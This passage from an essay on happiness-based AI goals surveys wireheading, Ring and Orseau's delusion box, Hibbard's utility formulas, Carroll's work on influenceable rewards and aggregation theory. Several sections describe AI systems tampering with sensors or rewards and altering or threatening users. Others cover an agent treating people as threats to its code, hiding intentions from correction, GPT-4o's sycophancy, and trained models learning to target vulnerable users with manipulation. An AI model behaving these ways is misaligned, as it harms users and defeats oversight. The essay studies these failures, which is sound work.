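All of these rules assume that the agent can still identify the members of D and their judgements. But a very capable agent will improve its model of the world, and the improved model may contain nothing that corresponds to "human". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. De Blanc uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. If an agent's goal is defined in one ontology and the agent adopts another, it faces an ontological crisis, because the goal may have no definite meaning in the new model.

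His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent understands the world better but doesn't know how to evaluate it.

One option is to define the goal only by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc was dissatisfied with this because programmers care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

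He looked instead for a way to translate the goal. Each state of the new model corresponds to some mixture of states of the old one, and its value is the average of their old values:

new value of state s = sum over old states o of (probability that s corresponds to o) × (old value of o)

His program finds the probabilities by searching for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tested it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it first believes has four positions and then learns has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

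The middle of the corridor is more relevant to the definition of a human. The program matched the new third position with the old second at a probability of 0.503 and with the old third at 0.496. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position, it would have valued the new third position about half as much as the old second. Suppose an agent's old model contains humans and machines, and its new one contains many kinds of information-processing system. An upload that resembles both might similarly be counted as half a human and get half a share. That share would depend on which observations the agent's models are meant to predict, rather than on anyone's judgement of what the upload deserves, because an upload converses much like a human but consumes much the same things as a machine.

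De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt, and it works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical to compute for large ones. Hibbard's rule avoids the half-share by having the agent ask people what they think of the upload. But the agent also has to find those people and recognise their judgements in its new model, so it needs a translation before it can hold the vote.

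The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that this sort of translation is harder for values than for facts. Scientists can drop a concept that no longer helps them predict anything. In his example, they discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, but kept and refined the concept of heat. An agent whose goal is to avoid human suffering cannot discard "suffering" in the same way. It has to redefine and extend the concept, which involves moral choices that observation does not settle. Armstrong makes the same point about "human". An AI might predict the world perfectly well atom by atom, but some concept still has to play the role of "human" in its goal.

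He also tried a small test on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In an old story, Plato defines man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. A second listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Claude agreed with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to the Plato story and remarked that the first listener should have used a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the "fellow" might be one.

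This is weak evidence about the model, since it comes from one prompt and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading. Many human readers would also take a "fellow" to be a person. One reader objected that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. Armstrong agreed that a system for describing scenes could solve this case, but he expected such systems to fail in other unfamiliar situations, as he thinks self-driving cars still do without human oversight. He also conceded that both sides can interpret the evidence as strong support for their own view. The example does show a practical problem with any vote on who is human, because the answer may depend on who describes the candidate and which features they mention.

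### Coherent extrapolated volition and its starting population

The same question arises in designs that do not aim at happiness. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. Someone has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky suggested starting with everyone now alive and letting the majority of their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. This is close to the rule Hibbard suggested a decade later, except that the voters are idealised.

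Idealised voters might still exclude people. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. His safeguard was a person, the Last Judge, who might look at the outcome and could stop the process but not alter it.

He was also unsure how to treat some of the people already in the starting population. If the machine extrapolated a six-month-old baby's mind in isolation, it might find no wish to become an ordinary adult, since the expectation that the baby will become one comes from its genes and parents. He mentioned people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease as similar cases. This was one reason he wanted the machine to follow humanity's collective wishes rather than each individual's separately.

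Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a longer list of hard cases for the starting population, including embryos, people in a permanent vegetative state, past and future people, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. Bostrom also asked whether each half of a patient's brain should have its own weight after surgeons have cut the connection between them, a case that already exists and raises the same question as copies. He considered starting with living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include others. He warned that if the machine acts only on broad agreement, a few ungenerous people could block protection for animals or digital minds.

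Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, defends starting with everyone now alive. If other mammals should be included, the extrapolated humans will decide to include them, whereas including them from the start might make a mistake permanent. The mammals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. But the page concedes that both arguments would equally justify including only the people who build the machine. The case for including all living humans is therefore political. They can object to the project or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary they might agree on without fighting. Babies and uncontacted tribes have no such power, and the page includes them mainly because it would be unkind to ignore them.

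A commenter on the page doubted that the boundary is so natural. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. Weighting people equally would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

Moret objected on moral grounds. Few people would accept a machine that extrapolated only the wishes of men, because even on reflection the men might not care about women equally. He thought that Yudkowsky's proposal puts animals and digital minds in the same position as the women, and that the machine should include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. This would protect many beings that a human majority might neglect, but it would also automatically admit the mass-produced voting bloc if its members might be sentient.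 Moret therefore has to rely on the foresight of those already included to prevent anyone from creating it.

Arbital proposes a different remedy for a cruel majority. The machine would first work out what all of humanity would want, then accept or reject the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If it rejected the result, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. This could prevent a majority from voting to enslave digital minds, but it gives the machine's builders a veto that nobody else has.

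## Measuring happiness without rewarding the agent for altering people

An agent that counts the right people and recognises happiness perfectly can still raise its reward by changing people instead of their circumstances. Robin Lee Powell's objection about people's pleasure centres concerns this danger. Someone whose pleasure centres are permanently active may feel exactly as much pleasure as she seems to, so the agent need not be mistaken in counting her as happy.

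### Pleasure and life satisfaction

Hibbard defended long-term life satisfaction as the goal and referred Powell to a review of psychological research that separates hedonic well-being (pleasure) from eudaimonic well-being (roughly, living fully and using one's abilities). Powell answered that the agent could just as well switch on people's "satisfaction centers". This objection is stronger than his original one because it applies to any state of mind. If feeling satisfied is a state of the brain, a skilled enough agent can produce that state directly and maintain it for a lifetime, so asking for long-term satisfaction does not rule this out.

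Hibbard describes a satisfied person as active, loved and doing meaningful work. That description excludes a woman lying in bed with an electrode in her brain, but the agent could still meet it by changing what people want. Suppose a lonely man works in a warehouse and longs to be a composer. The agent could remove his ambition and make him fond of the warehouse and of a colleague he now finds dull. He would then be active and sociable and find his work meaningful. Anyone who met him would think him satisfied, because they would see how he lives but not how he came by his tastes. The agent could also alter the observers, since in Hibbard's design it learns from them what satisfaction looks like.

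Hibbard asked Powell why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that they clearly would not want. Hibbard had made a similar appeal in 2003, writing that the happiness in his wife's voice motivates him, yet he never considers drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But a husband like this cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. An agent rewarded only for the sound would know that she did not want the drug and could use that knowledge to predict how she would resist.

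In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin advises caution about any goal that would give a high score to a life of direct brain stimulation, or to life in Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which supplies whatever experiences its user wants. He applies this test to the idea that AI should maximise the rewards from which human brains learn. A life high in these rewards might be good in many ways, since people seem to find friendship and learning rewarding. But if the brain generates its own reward signals, stimulation could produce a high-reward life without friends or learning.

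By 2015 Hibbard accepted that his first proposal, to reward an AI for expressions of happiness, might lead the AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. He classed this as a form of wireheading.

### The delusion box

The term "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. In AI it means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. An agent can do this by tampering with the reward signal, with its sensors or with the people it measures.

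In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied sensor tampering by imagining a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box is a function d that turns each observation from the world into the observation the agent receives. At first it changes nothing, but the agent writes the program for d as part of each action. An RL agent's reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. An agent rewarded for human happiness could similarly use the box to show itself happy people.

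The agent may be unsure whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Ring and Orseau compared the two policies:

value of using the box > P × 1

value of not using it < P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The comparison favours honesty because, if there is no box, the honest policy gets the maximum reward and trying to use a box gets nothing. Even so, using the box is better once P, the agent's probability that the box exists, exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects from honest work. If the agent expects 0.6, it will use the box once it is about 71% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure. Making honest work more rewarding therefore only delays the switch, unless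 honest work earns the maximum.

They reached the same conclusion about an agent whose goal depends on its observations and about one that tries to predict its observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself.

A deluded agent might still be harmful. Ring and Orseau noted that, unlike a human drug user, an RL agent with a delusion box can still reason and receive information about the world. They then allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simple version of this case, an optimal RL agent's reward stays at 1 as long as its program survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, and it might treat people mainly as a threat.

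These arguments are about ideal agents, which calculate the expected reward of every course of action and choose the one with the highest. They show which plans the goal favours, but not that a system trained by RL will discover such a plan or try to carry it out.

### Utility calculated from a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy for self-delusion was to calculate utility from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what it observes. He explained the idea with his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them as he wrote, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. Their happiness mattered to him, and a recording of happy dogs would not have satisfied him if he knew it was a recording. The formula is

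u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q_m) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and q_m is the model of the world that the agent has learned by time m. Each z is a possible history of the model's internal states, which include things the agent cannot see. P(z | h, q_m) is the probability of z given h and q_m, and u(h, z) is the utility if z is the actual history.

Hibbard illustrated this with a small artificial world of three on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and gains utility when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, which acts as a simple delusion box. Doing so would make it miss the random changes and start to guess wrongly, so it does better by leaving its sensors alone.

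In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this method with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and his wife now, and predicts that addiction would stop him valuing them. He acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways, just as a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

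This remedy does not stop the agent from altering the people whose happiness it measures. If the agent operates on a woman's brain and she is delighted with her life afterwards, an accurate model will represent her as delighted, so the agent is not deluded. Hibbard therefore also had to change whose judgement determines the utility.

### Asking people as they are now

The agent in Hibbard's book asks its simulated version of each person to rate possible futures. His initial formula for one person's rating was

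u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is one person in the counted population D.
- z′ is a possible future, written as a history of the model's internal states that runs from the past to some future moment.
- h_d(z′) is what happens to d in that future.
- u_d(z′) is the set of values that d has at the end of that future, which turns what happens to d into a rating.

The whole expression is therefore the rating that d's future self would give to her own life. The future z′ appears twice, so the agent can raise the rating either by improving her life or by changing her values. Hibbard replaced the formula with

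u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))

where z_m is the model's history up to the present time, m. The agent still considers what will happen to d in the future z′, but it uses the values she has now.

Suppose an unemployed woman wants a job. The agent can help her find one, or it can alter her brain so that she is delighted to be unemployed:

| Who rates the future | The agent finds her a job | The agent alters her brain |
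|---|---|---|
| Her future self: u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) | 0.8 | **1.0** |
| Her present self: u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′)) | **0.7** | 0.2 |

The agent alters her brain under the initial formula, which gains it 0.2, but finds her a job under the revised one. Her present values are already fixed when the agent chooses, so no action can make her present self easier to please. The operation now counts in the rating only as something that happens to her, and she dislikes the idea of it.

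This improves on asking for long-term satisfaction, because it gives the right answer even when the altered person would be sincerely and permanently satisfied. But if someone now wants a life of constant pleasure, the agent may well provide it. Hibbard could reply that this respects the person's own judgement, though a philosopher who thinks pleasure is not enough for a good life would disagree.

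The ratings are hard to obtain because the present woman has not lived through either future. Hibbard proposed that her simulated self should explore each one in an interactive visualisation and then rate it. The agent's model cannot predict her rating with certainty, so the agent averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Parents or guardians answer for young children.

The visualisation covers only a short period at the end of each future. In the example, the woman might see a cheerful version of herself at home and never learn about the operation. If this led her to rate that future at 0.75, the agent would alter her brain after all. Hibbard thought a good visualisation could reveal much about a person's health, freedom and happiness, and he expected people on the whole to give catastrophes low ratings. But a subtle change of character would be much harder to notice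 than a catastrophe. Showing the woman how the future came about would help, if she could follow the explanation.

The agent also needs an accurate model of people before it can safely act on their values. Hibbard proposed building a separate system that learns this model but takes no actions of its own. It would learn from the conversations of many simpler systems, each of which communicates with only one person. He argued that it would report its model honestly, because its success is measured by how well the model fits past data, which its reports cannot change.

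### When people's values change

The revised formula would eventually leave the agent serving values that people no longer hold. Hibbard proposed that the agent periodically learn a new model of the world and of people's values, replacing z_m with a more recent history. At each decision, it would use the most recent values it had learned.

The agent chooses its actions by people's current values, but it will later be updated to serve different ones. The update may look like a mistake by the current values, so the agent may have a reason to remove it from its own program. If the agent instead learns to value whatever people will value later, it again gains by changing what they value.

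Hibbard's later design, which he called a self-modelling agent, tries to avoid both problems. It examines its past actions and learns which ones led to high ratings, using values that it updates at every step. A filter is meant to catch the actions that raised ratings by changing people. For each past action, the agent calculates

δ = (rating of later events by people as they became) − (rating of the same events by people as they were just before the action)

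Both ratings concern the same events, so a positive δ measures how much the change in people's values has raised the rating. Hibbard suggested three tests. The strictest requires that δ is not positive at any later time, another that its average is not positive, and the third that it has no upward trend. An action that fails the chosen test receives a value of 0.

Suppose the agent puts a drug in a town's water. The inhabitants would have rated the following years at 0.4, but once drugged they rate them at 0.9, so δ is 0.5 and the agent learns to avoid the action. Now suppose it gives a reluctant child piano lessons. The child expects to hate years of practice and rates them at 0.4, but later comes to love music and rates the same years at 0.7. δ is 0.3, so the filter may reject the lessons too. The filter measures whether people became more favourable, not whether the change was good for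 them or how it happened. And because the agent learns from past actions, it has to infer how the filter would treat a kind of manipulation it has never tried.

### Carroll's eight objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem more generally. Its framework pairs each state of the world with a state of the person, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so an objective must specify which version of the person evaluates each moment.

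In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer, who rates it at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead has reason to convert him. They call this objective "real-time reward", and Hibbard's initial formula is close to it. Under "final reward", Bob's last self evaluates everything, so the AI has reason to convert him even if it looks only one step ahead. They think that standard training of language models on human ratings resembles final reward, since people judge an answer after they have read it.

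Hibbard's revised formula resembles "initial reward", under which Bob's starting self evaluates everything. If Bob starts out normal, the AI leaves him alone. But if he starts out believing conspiracy theories, it keeps exposing him to them, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Relearning his values may not help, because Bob the believer will say he wants more conspiracy theories. Hibbard's periodic update lets people's values develop, but it has the same weakness, because it accepts as genuine whatever values they have at the time of the update.

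Even initial reward can lead an AI to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. His AI assistant can motivate him to become a poet. Derek rates that future highly at the start, so the assistant keeps him writing even though he later rates each step at −10. Hibbard's revised formula removes the reward for making Derek easier to please, but the assistant may still change him to achieve something he already wants. An update would let the assistant take Derek's unhappiness into account, but only after it had made him unhappy.

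Carroll and colleagues compared five other objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her values develop further, and can still lead to cases like Derek's |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the AI leaves her preferences on their natural course | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
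| Myopic reward | The present person, about the next step only | Short-term manipulation can still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers must choose that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the AI could bring about, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | In Bob's case, only inaction passes |

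None of the eight objectives both prevents undesirable influence and leaves the AI reliably useful. Carroll and colleagues also point out that good and bad influence can produce the same ratings. If Bob's assistant were introducing him to exercise, the ratings might be identical, but many people would approve of the change. A formula that uses only the ratings therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

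Their results also bear on Hibbard's answer to Powell, which was that the agent should give great weight to the distant future. Changing someone often lowers reward at first and raises it later, so looking further ahead can give an agent more reason to do it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, where the AI can permanently switch a person from one way of evaluating events to another. If the average reward it can obtain after the switch is higher than any it could obtain without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will make the switch, provided it looks far enough ahead. Looking only a short way ahead has different dangers. Misleading headlines attract clicks today but destroy trust later, and an AI that considers only the next click will ignore the loss of trust.

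They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that an assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than try to satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible. Such a standard might forbid secret manipulation even if the user would later be glad of it. It would handle the drug in the water better than Hibbard's filter, but the agent would no longer be maximising human happiness.

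### User satisfaction in "the era of experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, propose a version of Hibbard's idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect new agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. These agents would draw their rewards from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would select and combine these signals according to the user's goal. If the user asked to become fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would also report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

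This resembles Hibbard's 2004 design, which used separate learning processes for recognising happiness and for acting. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured quantities as the lower-level one. Silver suggested in a podcast that if an AI whose overall goal was human well-being started to make too many paperclips, it would notice people's distress and change course. He added that making this safe still needed an enormous amount of research.

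Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on this type of agent, thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a capable agent could raise its fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching her step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on her feedback, the agent can force her to give good feedback. If it depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent can modify her to show more of one and less of the other. This is Powell's objection, with the added possibility that the agent threatens the user.

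Byrnes also considers whether adjusting the reward would solve the problem. He imagines a hundred measurable quantities, with user feedback determining how much weight each receives. If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, the feedback cannot select a safe one. An agent maximising one combination also has a reason to stop the user from changing it. Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour might reduce the danger, but it would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

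Byrnes's examples make a strong case against the reward signals that Silver and Sutton list. They do not prove that every reward fails, and Byrnes thinks a good one probably exists. He also accepts that developers can keep correcting bad behaviour by changing the reward and retraining, but he expects this to stop working once an agent is capable enough to anticipate the correction and hide its intentions.

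Hibbard sees people who refuse an addictive drug as a model for an agent that avoids wireheading. Byrnes sees them as learners whose goals have come to differ from their built-in reward, and who may even take medicine to stop the drug from being rewarding. This is good for the person but worrying for a programmer who relies on reward to control what an agent wants. A real agent might therefore refuse the delusion box and still not care about human happiness.

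### What happens when developers train on approval

No developer has built Hibbard's agent, but companies have trained language models on their users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

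One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the company thought several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have caused the problem together, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. The episode still shows how easily approval can mislead developers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users in comparison tests liked it.

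OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Relying on long-term satisfaction was also Hibbard's answer to Powell. It should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but may not help if a model gradually changes what satisfies them.

In a controlled experiment described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

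Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an inspector reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll also warn against expecting too much from further safety training, or from using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to treat people differently according to how easily it can influence them, without anyone intending this. Because the users were simulated, it does not measure how often real people would reward manipulation.

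Evidence from real users supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It compared the share of positive ratings across all conversations with the share among those with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It concluded that users rate the risky conversations favourably, at least in the short term. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky answer.

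In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues tested how approval from an AI affects people. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average, as The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* (2026) reports. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Strangers on a forum may be harsher than friends would be, which would make the models look more indulgent by comparison. But the models also endorsed clearly harmful actions, such as forging a signature, 47% of the time.

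The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants read about an imaginary conflict and received either a flattering or a more critical answer from an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. A single flattering conversation reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve the conflict by up to 28%, yet participants preferred the flattering models. A more neutral tone made no difference. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist".

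An AI may also change how much people enjoy one another's company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that supports users' views with a neutral one, and in two of its studies also with one that challenges them. It found that flattering AI makes contact with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. If so, users may later rate the AI more favourably partly because they have come to enjoy human company less. Hibbard's revised formula would require asking people beforehand whether they wanted to change in this way, which a company cannot learn from ratings it collects afterwards.

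## Combining the welfare of many living people

Suppose an agent knows whose welfare counts and has an honest rating of every possible future from each of those people. It still has to combine each future's ratings into one number before it can choose. This is hard even if nobody is born or dies.

### Why rankings are not enough

Suppose the agent knows only how three people rank three futures from best to worst. Ann ranks them X, Y, Z; Ben ranks them Y, Z, X; and Cal ranks them Z, X, Y. If the agent follows the majority on each pair, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

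The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one complete and transitive ranking for the group. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
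- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose every preference becomes the group's.

The third condition prevents the agent from guessing how strongly people feel. If Ann ranks ten other futures between X and Y and Ben ranks none between them, Ann may well care more about the difference, but a rule that used this clue would break the condition.

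Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when people rate futures with numbers, if each person's numbers have their own scale. Ann may rate X six points above Y while Ben rates Y three points above X, but without a common scale the agent can't tell whether six of Ann's points are worth more than three of Ben's. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish such a scale, although parents compare their children's welfare when they decide which of two crying children to comfort first.

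### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes and delivers

John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging result in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function uᵢ represents them, and that the group's preferences obey the same axioms. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. It follows that the group's utility, apart from a constant, is a weighted sum:

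W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

If the group also prefers any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive.

Hibbard's agent maximises expected utility, so it already obeys the axioms that Harsanyi imposed on the group. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives some support to adding up people's ratings, but it does not determine the weights. A utility function that represents someone's preferences over gambles has no natural unit, so doubling all of Ann's numbers and halving her weight changes nothing. This means that equal weights are meaningful only after someone has chosen a scale for each person's numbers.

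Sen also questioned whether these utilities measure welfare. A cautious woman may turn down a gamble on a life she considers much better than her own. Hibbard's agent asks people to rate futures, not gambles, so the ratings may not be utilities in Harsanyi's sense. Someone who rejects the theorem's conclusion could object on these grounds.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Hibbard conceded that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings. He added them anyway, because an agent that can't combine people's values can serve only one person, who would then be a dictator. He put the ratings on a common scale by limiting each one to the range 0 to 1.

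The limit prevents a "utility monster", an imaginary being whose enjoyment is so intense that an agent maximising total welfare would give it everything. But the limit also hides real differences in what people have at stake. Suppose the agent can either cure a man's chronic pain or improve his neighbour's view, and each of them gives 1 to getting what he wants and 0 to going without. The agent then counts the two wishes equally, so the scale favours people with less at stake.

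People don't have to use the whole rating scale. As Hibbard points out, someone who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the agent's choices. Someone whose ratings all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone whose ratings run from 0 to 1, so moderate people count for less than those who think in extremes. Moderate people could exaggerate their ratings to make up for it. The agent's use of simulated people wouldn't prevent this, because an accurate simulation of someone who exaggerates will exaggerate too.

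The agent could instead rescale the ratings so that everyone's worst future gets 0 and everyone's best gets 1. The result then depends on which futures the scale includes. Suppose the best future a man and a woman can each imagine is a good life, which both rate 10 points above a dull one. The worst future he can imagine is 10 points below the dull life, while the worst she can imagine is torture, 1,000 points below it. After rescaling, the gap between the good and dull lives is 10/20 = 0.5 for him and 10/1,010, or about 0.01, for her. He therefore has about fifty times her influence over the choice between those two lives, only because she can imagine a worse future than he can.

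Another common method makes each person's ratings add up to 1. In this example, Dora strongly prefers one future and Emil is happy with either of the other two:

| | Future X | Future Y | Future Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, worst 0 and best 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Emil, worst 0 and best 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | **1.2** | 1 |
| Dora, adding up to 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Emil, adding up to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
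| Total | **0.83** | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Changing the scale takes the decision away from Emil because he is easier to please. Either party could naturally object that the choice between the two scales isn't neutral, and neither scale follows from the preferences themselves.

### Three ways to combine ratings

Hibbard considered three formulas. Let r_d be the rating that person d gives to a future, and |D| the number of people in the counted population D. The average rule is

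U = (sum over d in D of r_d) / |D|

The worst-off rule, or maximin, is his version of Rawls:

U = the lowest r_d in D

The formula he settled on uses concave weighting:

U = (sum over d in D of f(r_d)) / |D|

The function f turns each rating into another number between 0 and 1. It rises less and less steeply as the rating increases, so the agent gains more by raising a low rating than by raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard compared this to progressive taxation. The square root is a simple example, except that its slope is infinite at 0, which his definition excludes. Raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to its square root, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05.

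Here are three futures for the same three people:

| Future | Ratings | Average | Lowest | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.1 | 0.738 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.567 | **0.5** | 0.752 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.3 | **0.733** | 0.3 | **0.832** |

The average rule ranks A above B, while the other two rank B above A. The worst-off rule ranks B above C, while the other two rank C above B. An agent using the square-root rule will let the third person's welfare fall from 0.5 to 0.3 if the others gain enough, but not to 0.1 for the gains that A offers.

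A different f can reverse these choices. If f raises each rating to a power p, then p = 1 gives the average rule and p = 0.5 gives the square root. A remains better than B until p falls to about 0.61. A designer can't work out the right p from the ratings, because p determines how much one person's rating should count against another's.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that concave weighting can make an agent reject an option that everyone affected prefers. Suppose the agent can give Ann and Ben 0.45 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. If their ratings also measure their attitudes to gambles, both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected rating of 0.5. An agent that averages the square roots of their ratings refuses the toss, because it scores 0.5 and the certain outcome scores 0.67. An agent following the worst-off rule also refuses. A defender of this refusal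 can reply that one of them ends up with nothing however the coin lands.

### The person whom nothing consoles

Suppose one man in a city of a million rates every future open to him between 0.02 and 0.03. Under the worst-off rule, the agent prefers a future where he is at 0.03 and everyone else is at 0.1 to one where he is at 0.02 and everyone else is at 0.9. It will devote everything to him as long as he is the worst off and can still gain a little. If he rates every future at 0, the lowest rating is always 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another. Economists often break such ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, a rule called leximin. The agent would then help the rest of the city when the man can't gain at all, but it would still put him first when he can gain slightly.

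The square root gives the person at 0.02 limited priority. Raising him to 0.03 counts for more than raising four people from 0.5 to 0.51, but for less than raising five.

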